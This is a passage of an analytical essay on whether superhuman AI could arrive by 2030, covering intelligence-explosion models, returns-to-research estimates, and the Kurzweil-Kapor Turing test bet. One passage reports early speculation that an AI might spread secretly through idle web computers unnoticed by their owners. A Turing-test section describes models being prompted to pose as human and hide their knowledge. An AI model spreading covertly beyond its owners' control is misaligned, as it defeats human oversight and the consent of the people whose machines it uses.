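Machines did come to help with AI research, but this doesn't prove that their help was necessary. The models of early 2025 could already write programs and pass professional exams, and Anthropic's engineers had built theirs while writing nearly all the code themselves. METR's comparison also points against the help being necessary, since METR found steady progress followed by faster progress. If progress had stalled until AI began to help, that would have been good evidence that people could not continue alone.

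This covers only the progress made so far. Without AI's help, people might have continued at the old rate and reached human-level AI later, or they might have run into the complexity that Vinge feared. Developers are unlikely to stop using AI to find out which. Cotra's point about easy ideas gives some reason to think that AI's help will eventually become necessary. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a company must keep adding labour to maintain its pace, and it cannot keep expanding its workforce exponentially for ever.

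AI also remains weak at the part of research that would matter most if people reached their limit. Anthropic still considers its researchers better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It argues that this need not be decisive, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That is a fair description of recent years. But if human-level AI needs a new idea, such as a better method of continual learning, automating the routine work would help people test candidate ideas without supplying the right one.

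Help from computers could determine whether human-level AI arrives by 2030, even if researchers could eventually build it without that help. About 49 months remain until the end of 2030. If developers improved their models at twice the earlier rate throughout, which is METR's central estimate, they would make about eight years' worth of progress at the old pace. At 1.4 times, the lower estimate, they would make less than six years' worth. Someone who thinks unaided researchers would have reached human-level AI in 2033 should therefore take 2030 seriously if the central estimate holds across the industry, but not if the lower one does.

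## How fast a self-improving machine could improve

Yudkowsky's essay "Staring Into the Singularity" gives a simple picture of how progress might speed up once machines do the research. Suppose researchers need 18 months to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs that run on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work takes nine months by the calendar. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and so on:

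18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months

The series never ends but its sum is finite, so in theory computers become infinitely fast after three years. Physics rules that out, but even ten doublings would make a computer about a thousand times as fast, and the tenth would finish about a day before the three years were up. Progress would be deceptively slow at first, since the first doubling takes half the total time.

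### When the series starts

In *The Dazzle Effect*, posted to a mailing list in August 2001, Hixson (2001) started the series in March of that year and calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the series was a metaphor, not a projection. Yudkowsky said it could begin only once AI researchers as good as human ones were running on existing chips, and that until then computers would keep doubling in speed every 18 months. In September 1998, Yudkowsky had already called the series an illustration, because nothing justified extending the 18-month doubling forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities.

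He told Hixson that with human-equivalent AI, the curve would probably go vertical "after a couple of weeks, not a couple of years", because the machine could improve its own software and take over more hardware without waiting for anyone to design new chips. His correction moved the start of the series to an unknown date and made it run nearly eighty times as fast.

Hixson accepted the word "metaphor" but rejected the idea of a sharp starting point. Computers already took part in nearly every phase of chip design, so he thought the feedback had begun years earlier and was hard to notice on the early part of the curve. He also warned that trend curves are notoriously unreliable, and remembered one that projected infinite electrical power by about 1984.

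Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, proposed a way to tell weak feedback from strong. In his example of weak feedback, Intel's engineers have to work with ten-year-old computers. He guessed that the next doubling of chip speed would take them 19 months instead of 18, because computing power was not what limited them. In his example of strong feedback, the engineers are programs running on Intel's chips, and chips from six doublings in the future would make them work 64 times as fast. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on the hardware of 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy clusters of old machines and barely notice the cost, though he admitted he did not know how much computing the physics of new chips required.

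The AI of 2026 falls between these two cases, doing some of the research but not all. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, the feedback became noticeable before human-level AI arrived, as Hixson said it would, although he was about 25 years early in seeing it.

### Early objections

Hanson raised a more basic objection in the September 1998 discussion he organised. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that the rate of growth had not changed much over the past century even though computers had become vastly faster.

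Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that there was probably a threshold. The world's computers still did very little thinking compared with its brains, so their speed could not yet show up in the growth figures. After a few decades, they would make up most of the total. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their capacity then grew to thousands or millions of times humanity's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

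Hanson replied that even this would not produce growth as fast as Vinge described. If computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its present rate, the economy might double every two years. That would be a revolution, since the world economy takes around twenty years to double, but it is still far slower than the "month or two" in Vinge's essay. I think Finney explained why past computers had made so little difference to growth, and Hanson was right that this did not establish how much difference future ones would make.

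Hanson also objected to the halving series. He argued that if twice as much thinking halves the time to the next doubling, hiring more hardware researchers should have shortened the doubling time, but it had not. Later research supports his objection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress, because people find the easy ideas first.

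Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in 2008. He argued that extra researchers get in one another's way, so ten thousand cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a century. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster does not have this problem. He added that better minds also differ from faster ones, since a chimpanzee given four years cannot do what a person does in one. But faster and better minds also run out of easy ideas, and sooner.

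Bradbury put a ceiling of tenfold to hundredfold on the gain from software alone, a figure he attributed to Kurzweil and Moravec. This ceiling limited how far a machine could improve, not how fast. The only smooth route he could imagine was for the program to spread secretly through idle computers on the web, where slow connections would hold it back and alarmed owners might unplug it. Leitl thought the owners would not notice, because most of them are asleep at night and a low-priority program is practically invisible to its user. He also expected AI to need molecular circuits, which he thought would give it a foothold in manufacturing at the smallest scale.

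Bradbury's hundredfold ceiling now looks too low. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training about six times more efficient each year, a rate that passes a factor of 100 in about two years and seven months. Some of those gains depended on larger computers, so this is not quite the case Bradbury had in mind. Yet his ceiling would not have prevented greater-than-human intelligence even if correct. A human-level program that becomes a hundred times more efficient can run a hundred times as fast on the same machine, if its work can use the extra speed, which would make it superhuman in Vinge's weak sense.

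### Kurzweil's missing fifteen years

In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge gave shorter times for hard and soft takeoffs than in his 2003 notes. A hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours" and have no obvious precursors. A soft one would last years, and people might not agree on when it began or ended. Vinge compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. He listed Kurzweil and Moravec among the writers who described a soft takeoff.

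In June 2002, Vinge and Kurzweil answered questions online (*Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, 2002). Kurzweil said that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and in doing so soar past human intelligence, because machines can share what they know and their computing power keeps growing. But he did not expect technology to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until the mid-2040s. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how both dates could be right.

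Kurzweil answered that one such machine would not change history immediately. People would have to build many more, the machines would have to develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology, and all this would need time to mature. Vinge was more open to a fast transition, and said later in the chat that the second and third generations could follow within weeks.

Four days later Yudkowsky described the two dates as "absolutely bizarre". He also recalled asking Kurzweil, at an earlier meeting, why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil had replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that in Kurzweil's picture, technological progress produces superhuman minds and then continues at the same pace.

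Kurzweil's answer is less strange than Yudkowsky thought. If each doubling is harder than the last, keeping Moore's law on course takes ever more and better researchers, and AI could supply them. But the growing difficulty would have to offset the faster research almost exactly, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if researchers a million times faster than people were just enough to keep the old trend going.

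The disagreement matters less than it seems for the question about 2030. Kurzweil expected machines to pass human intelligence by 2029, and he expected them to change the world over the next fifteen years. By Vinge's definition, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was 2029.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. They disagreed mainly about whether a single small project could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

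Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help to improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it is efficient enough to enter and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century long before other people did, yet his tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding. Hanson thought the tools fell short because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

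Yudkowsky replied that the feedback from Engelbart's inventions was too weak for exponential growth. He compared it to buying a bond and spending the interest instead of reinvesting it. Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips," Yudkowsky wrote. The inventions made Engelbart's engineers a little faster, but not by enough to produce the next round of inventions much sooner.

In the comments on that argument, Hanson said it was an open question whether any particular loop leads to accelerating growth, and that Yudkowsky's model left out elements that even the simplest growth models usually include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, and that a loop with poor enough returns runs more slowly than the process it replaces.

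AI has so far advanced more in the way Hanson described, through large companies and a research community that share thousands of small improvements. But Engelbart's tools never did the engineering themselves, whereas AI now writes most of the code at companies that build it. The self-improving machine Yudkowsky cared about is therefore closer than it was in 2008, though an industry is approaching it rather than a small team.

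### The growth equation

The roboticist Moravec had already put the question into mathematics. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies the speed. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, speed becomes infinite at a definite time. In the case he considered most realistic, people keep up their steady pace while computers contribute more and more:

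dW/dt = 1 + V

This curve looks just like Moore's law for a long time before it turns sharply upward, so a smooth past trend is poor evidence against a later takeoff.

Moravec soon decided that he had been too generous, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He then asked how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that if a quantity's growth rate is proportional to a power of its size, the quantity becomes infinite in a finite time for any power above 1, though that time is far in the future if the power is only slightly above 1. If the power is exactly 1, the quantity grows exponentially and never becomes infinite.

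Researchers now apply the same kind of equation to AI software:

dA/dt = c × A^s

Here A is the quality of the software, usually measured by how much a given amount of computing power can achieve with it, and c is a constant. Better AI does more research, which raises s, while harder remaining problems lower it. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the one before.

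If s is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series, and improvement reaches infinity on paper after twice the length of the first doubling. If s is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and improvement still reaches infinity on paper, but after 3.4 times the length of the first doubling. If s is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is roughly Kurzweil's view. If s is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion. AI keeps improving, but the tenth doubling takes three and a half times as long as the first.

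### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists usually estimate a related quantity, the returns to research effort (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI has taken over all the research and its workforce grows in line with its efficiency. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. The two quantities are related by s = 1 + β(r − 1), where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, so they are equal when β is 1.

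Ho and Whitfill (2025) made the best-known recent estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by comparing progress in three fields of AI with the growth in research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) adds his own estimate and collects others, including one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues and one by Davidson and Houlden (2025) from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

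| Field | Estimated by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the computing needed to run them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, the remaining field, runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central values favour acceleration, but none of the studies measured how AI improves when AI does the research. The studies also rely on rough proxies for research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, so their estimates depend on where they drew the field's boundaries.

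Chan and colleagues averaged the figures for the three fields and got s = 1.39, which means each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. They started from the present rate, at which better software halves the computation needed for training about every four and a half months. On those assumptions, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 17 months of full automation.

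This result depends on more than r. The averaged figures imply that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.6, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate one another's work. In Tadepalli's model, the factor is at most 2. With that limit and the same r, s falls to about 1.28, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17.

Progress could also be faster than they estimate, because their estimate starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much of it as current models do. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so if the extra labour were useful, research could speed up sharply as soon as it was fully automated, before any feedback began.

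Tadepalli makes his own estimate by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, according to several sources he combines, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress would slow if that figure were below 2.

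He also drops the assumption that AI has taken over all the research. In his model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to take over new tasks quickly enough. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computers has to be divided among all of them. He measures how quickly AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people.

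The returns on that side come to 3.45, well above 1, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli drew values for all the uncertain quantities at random, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. I think this means the evidence cannot settle the matter. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

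All these estimates of r may be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly in the years they cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training, and counting those would make r higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and therefore the likelihood of an explosion.

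The value of r cannot stay above 1 for ever, because software must eventually reach physical limits. Estimates of how far away those limits are rest largely on guesswork. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how much further efficiency could improve after matching the brain's. In reply to criticism, Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than their model allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

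### Whether experiments would hold it back

The growth equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Having a million AI researchers would not multiply the number of chips available for their experiments by a million. Tadepalli says his model does not cover this.

How much it matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. A standard formula in economics describes this with a parameter, ρ. With labour L, computing power for experiments K, and equal weights on both, the rate of research is:

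(½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, each input is of limited use without the other. When both start at 1 and labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero, and research cannot go faster than (½)^(1/ρ) times its original rate. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, for which the limit is about 30, still enough for thirty years of progress in one. If ρ is −1, the limit is 2. The objection could therefore be very strong or nearly irrelevant, depending on the value of ρ, which nobody knows well.

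*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. Its main model implies that labour replaces computing power easily, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. A second version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. In that version, labour can hardly replace computing power, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. The same data thus support opposite conclusions depending on that assumption, and the measures of wages and of the computing power used for research were rough.

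A common reply is that better software also allows more experiments. If a program needs half as much computation, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of it on the same chips. But this gain disappears if developers use the savings to train larger models and must then test their ideas at the larger scale. Chan and colleagues point out that people can already predict a good deal about large training runs from very small ones, and that AI researchers might learn to do it better. I find this more convincing than the argument from better software, but nobody knows how far small runs can replace large ones, and some methods show their value only at large scale.

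Experiments also take time, and a leading model can take three months or more to train. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the first three doublings take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, so the third would be shorter than one training run. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, ten doublings would take about 32 months instead of 18. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding faster ways to train.

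Phil Trammell raises a related difficulty in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even millions of automated researchers have to divide up a problem, coordinate and combine their results. If some steps must follow others, extra researchers have to wait, which could delay an explosion until well after AI has taken over the research.

### From human-level AI in 2028 to superhuman AI by 2030

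If AI reaches human level in mid-2028 and takes over AI research completely, 30 months remain until the end of 2030. Whether superhuman AI arrives by then depends on the length of the first doubling, the number of doublings between human-level and superhuman AI, and s. The table uses 4.5 months for the first doubling and ignores limits on experiments.

| s | 3 doublings (8-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
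|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.39 | 11 months | 18 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 14 months | 45 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.8 | 16 months | 7.6 years | 38 years |

The distance hardly matters when s is well above 1, because the later doublings take almost no time, but it matters more than anything else when s is 1 or less. If superhuman AI is only three doublings away from human level, it can be expected by 2030 with any value in the table. If it takes ten, s must be at least about 1.14 for it to arrive by then, and the published estimates of r fall both above and below that value.

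Nobody knows how many doublings it takes. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would let a company run a thousand times as many human-level researchers, or perhaps run some of them much faster, which would make them superhuman in Vinge's weak sense. It would not necessarily produce a mind with better ideas. The single letter A covers both gains in efficiency and gains in ability, and Chan and colleagues admit that they do not know how to weigh one against the other.

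The length of the first doubling also matters. If it took 18 months, as in Yudkowsky's series, ten doublings would take almost 36 months even with s = 2, and would miss the deadline. The scenario with a three-month training run for every doubling takes 32 months, so it also misses the deadline, but only by two months.

A later start would leave less time for improvement. If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2029, ten doublings would have to fit into a year, which would require an s of about 1.7. That is above the average Chan and colleagues use, but within the range of some estimates.

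## The bet on a machine passing the Turing test by 2029

In April 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, his date for human-level AI. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which.

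*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) has stakes of $20,000. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The bet requires less of a machine than Vinge's forecast does, since a machine could pass for a person without being more intelligent than one. But the bet is much easier to settle, because it has written rules, a committee to apply them and a deadline one year before Vinge's.

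### The rules

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil and Kapor each join a three-person committee or name someone to take their place, and together they choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. All four candidates try to seem human and may lie about their lives. The computer may not include a person or living neurons, so intelligence amplification could fulfil Vinge's forecast but not win the bet for Kurzweil.

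To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

The ranking condition is harder to meet than it looks. A machine so humanlike that the judges could only rank the candidates at random would meet the first condition in 84 per cent of trials but the ranking condition in only 56 per cent, assuming each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine.

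The rules also require at least three trials in a session without specifying how many the computer must pass. The perfect imitator would win a three-trial session 92 per cent of the time if one pass is enough, but 18 per cent of the time if it must pass all three. The committee will need to settle this before the judges start.

### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's replies

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued roughly as follows:

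1. Human experience depends on having a body, living in a physical environment, feeling emotions and being conscious.
2. A computer has none of these, so it cannot have human experiences.
3. Most of what people learn from experience is tacit, meaning that they never write it down and often could not put it into words.
4. A machine that learns from text will therefore lack this knowledge, and a smart judge who asks about it will expose the machine.

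Kapor could imagine a computer that got a perfect score on a college entrance exam or won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these required only stored facts. IBM's Watson did win *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Kapor expected a judge to recognise such a machine as easily as she would recognise a person with a vast memory and little understanding.

Kurzweil (2002) answered each of Kapor's points in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*. He said machines would have bodies, both real and virtual. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thought and called responding to emotion the most complex thing people do. But he expected engineers to learn how emotion works by reverse engineering the brain. Kapor had also argued that hormones regulate emotion and that nobody knew whether the mind was only information processing. Kurzweil replied that the hormone system is far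 simpler than the brain and carries much less information.

On consciousness, Kurzweil pointed out that the test measures performance. A machine has to describe itself and other people convincingly, and whether it is really aware does not affect the result. This reply is sufficient for the bet, because Kapor assumed that a machine without consciousness could not imitate it in conversation and did not explain why.

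Kurzweil thought the point about book learning was Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing huge amounts of human interaction over the web.

Neither man expected the language models that came closest to passing. The models learned to converse mostly from text, which Kapor had thought impossible. They also did so without bodies or the study of the emotional brain, both of which Kurzweil had thought they would need.

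### Whether a trick could pass

Kurzweil treats the test as a measure of human-level intelligence because he believes that a machine without such intelligence could not pass by trickery if the judges are competent and the rules are sound. In his reply to Kapor, he concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it would have to invent a human past, and an invented past is harder to defend than a real one.

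The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, known as "Blockhead", that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one each time. *Turing test* lists it among the famous objections to the test. Blockhead would always pass without thinking, so passing does not logically require intelligence. But nobody could build it, because even if a judge sends 100 messages in two hours and has only ten choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Kurzweil needs only the weaker claim that every practical way of passing requires intelligence.

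A more serious difficulty is that people are easy to fool. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at a well-publicised event that it was human. The boy's supposed age and foreign background excused its mistakes. Kurzweil rejected the result and published his own unimpressive conversation with the program. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passes, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet's two-hour interviews are a good length because they make excuses like the boy's age harder to sustain.

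Kurzweil's claim that a machine must surpass people is weaker. Keeping up a false life story takes unusual skill, but a con artist can have that skill without being more intelligent than his victims. A machine could also be much better than people at inventing a past but worse at planning a project.

### Trials with language models

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the first program to do better than people in a controlled Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the program in half the games. Jones and Bergen (2026), in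 *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute trial with 205 people from Prolific, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the program. "Persona" means the researchers told the model to behave like an introverted 19-year-old interested in internet culture.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
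|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The interrogators usually identified it as a machine, so they were not merely guessing. But GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, despite being far more capable in other ways.

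The persona made a large difference even though the plain instructions also told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. This counts against Kurzweil's premise, at least for short tests, because people supplied the strategy. Jones and Bergen reply that surface tricks cannot explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than half of the real people it competed against. Their reply is fair for conversational skill but weaker for reasoning, because interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the five-minute games and made small talk in 61 per cent.

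The same trials bear on Kapor's claim about tacit experience. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine, and interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer questions about being in love or feeling the wind because people have written so much about both. Kapor may still be right that much of human knowledge is never written down, but what people have written was enough for a model to talk about ordinary life for a quarter of an hour.

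Other trials have given less clear-cut results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a program. Players who met a program recognised it 60 per cent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people identified real group discussions correctly 61 per cent of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges, and found the gap between people and AI narrowing (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, 2026). Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included captioning pictures and estimating colours.

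### How different the bet's conditions are

Time is the most obvious difference. In the longest trial by Jones and Bergen, each interrogator divided 15 minutes between two conversations, giving each seven and a half minutes of attention. A judge in the bet gives each candidate two hours, or 16 times as much. In that time, the judge can teach a candidate an invented game and see how well the candidate plays, or return to a story from the first ten minutes and look for contradictions.

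These trials leave it unclear how much the extra time would help. In the two Prolific trials, interrogators chose Llama 3.1 as the human 65 per cent of the time with five minutes and 56 per cent with 15. With about 150 games in each trial, chance could easily produce that difference. In the five-minute trial, interrogators did better against Llama when the game ran longer, but in the 15-minute trial the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

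The bet's judges are also likely to be better at telling a machine from a human. Jones and Bergen used students and paid volunteers as interrogators, while Kapor sits on the committee that chooses the bet's judges and has good reason to want experts who know how language models fail. Jones and Bergen recommend tests of an hour or more, tests with experts in AI or psychology, and tests in which interrogators practise first. Their results make a Kurzweil victory plausible, but they are weak evidence about what a trained judge could discover in two hours.

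### Where the bet stands

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have held or scheduled a session under the bet's rules. Kurzweil can call one at any time if he pays for it, and he would not lose the bet if an early attempt failed. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes an interview in which he expected many things in 2026 to resemble such AI, but thought that people "really won't be convinced" that year and might be in 2027 or 2028. He has not called a session, which fits that view. Kapor does not seem to have commented publicly on the bet recently. In 2002 he wrote that he looked forward to comparing notes with Kurzweil in 2029.

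The newest available forecasts on the bet itself are a year old. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance in November 2025. Users of the play-money market Manifold put the same question at 55 per cent that month in *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. They may have doubted that a machine could pass, or that the committee would hold a proper test in time.

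Metaculus (2022) also asks when an AI will pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", regardless of who runs it. In October 2025 the central estimate was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. By 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system on 8 November 2030. According to The Decoder, such a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meet other requirements. Unless forecasters became much more pessimistic about the test in the meantime, they seem to expect some of the other requirements to take longer.

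### What a win for Kurzweil would show

A machine could pass the test and still be unable to do an ordinary job. An accountant spends weeks on a company's books, chases missing documents and remembers what went wrong the year before. A judge could ask the machine how to do this work, but could not tell from two hours of chat whether it could finish it. Llama 3.1, which interrogators picked as the human slightly more than half the time in the 15-minute trial, could not have replaced most office workers.

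A far more capable machine could also fail by answering too well. If a judge asks a candidate to multiply two six-digit numbers, an instant correct answer gives the machine away, so it must hesitate, make a mistake or refuse. The persona instructions given to GPT-4.5, reprinted in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), included the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." In an earlier test, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the researchers likewise told GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths. Interrogators who judged a candidate human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

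People who think language models pass the Turing test disagree about what that shows. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the models arguably do pass, and compared this to the way people once attributed understanding to ELIZA. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argues, in a talk described by the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, that human-level AI has arrived by reasonable standards, including Turing's. He also cites the models' success in mathematics competitions and scientific research, so his conclusion does not depend on conversation alone. *RogueAI* (2026) reports that few researchers consider passing the test in casual settings good evidence of intelligence, because fluent text is no longer rare.

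Passing the bet's own test would be better evidence than that. If expert judges spent two hours setting puzzles, teaching new rules and checking for contradictions, they would probably detect a machine that could not reason about unfamiliar things. Passing would therefore be strong evidence that a machine can match ordinary people in most of what they can do through conversation, and it would refute Kapor's claim that a machine without human experience could not do this.

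Passing the test would be very weak evidence of greater-than-human intelligence. The judges compare the machine with ordinary people, and the best it can do is seem as human as they do or slightly more so. A machine that had just reached human level might receive the same score as one that could outperform every scientist alive, though the second would have to hide most of its ability.

A win for Kapor would need equally careful interpretation. If the judges caught every machine because it lost track of the conversation or could not learn a simple game, that would be real evidence against superhuman AI by 2030, since only a year would remain. If the machines were caught because they knew too much or answered too quickly, Kapor's win would give no reason to doubt Vinge's date.

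## What AI systems could and could not do at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no AI system was human-level, meaning able to do practically all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. None was superhuman, which would require outperforming the best people across nearly the same range. The best systems outperformed almost everyone in parts of mathematics and programming but still failed at some things most people find easy. The chance of superhuman AI by 2030 depends heavily on how quickly those weaknesses are shrinking.

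### Results in mathematics

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of that number. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

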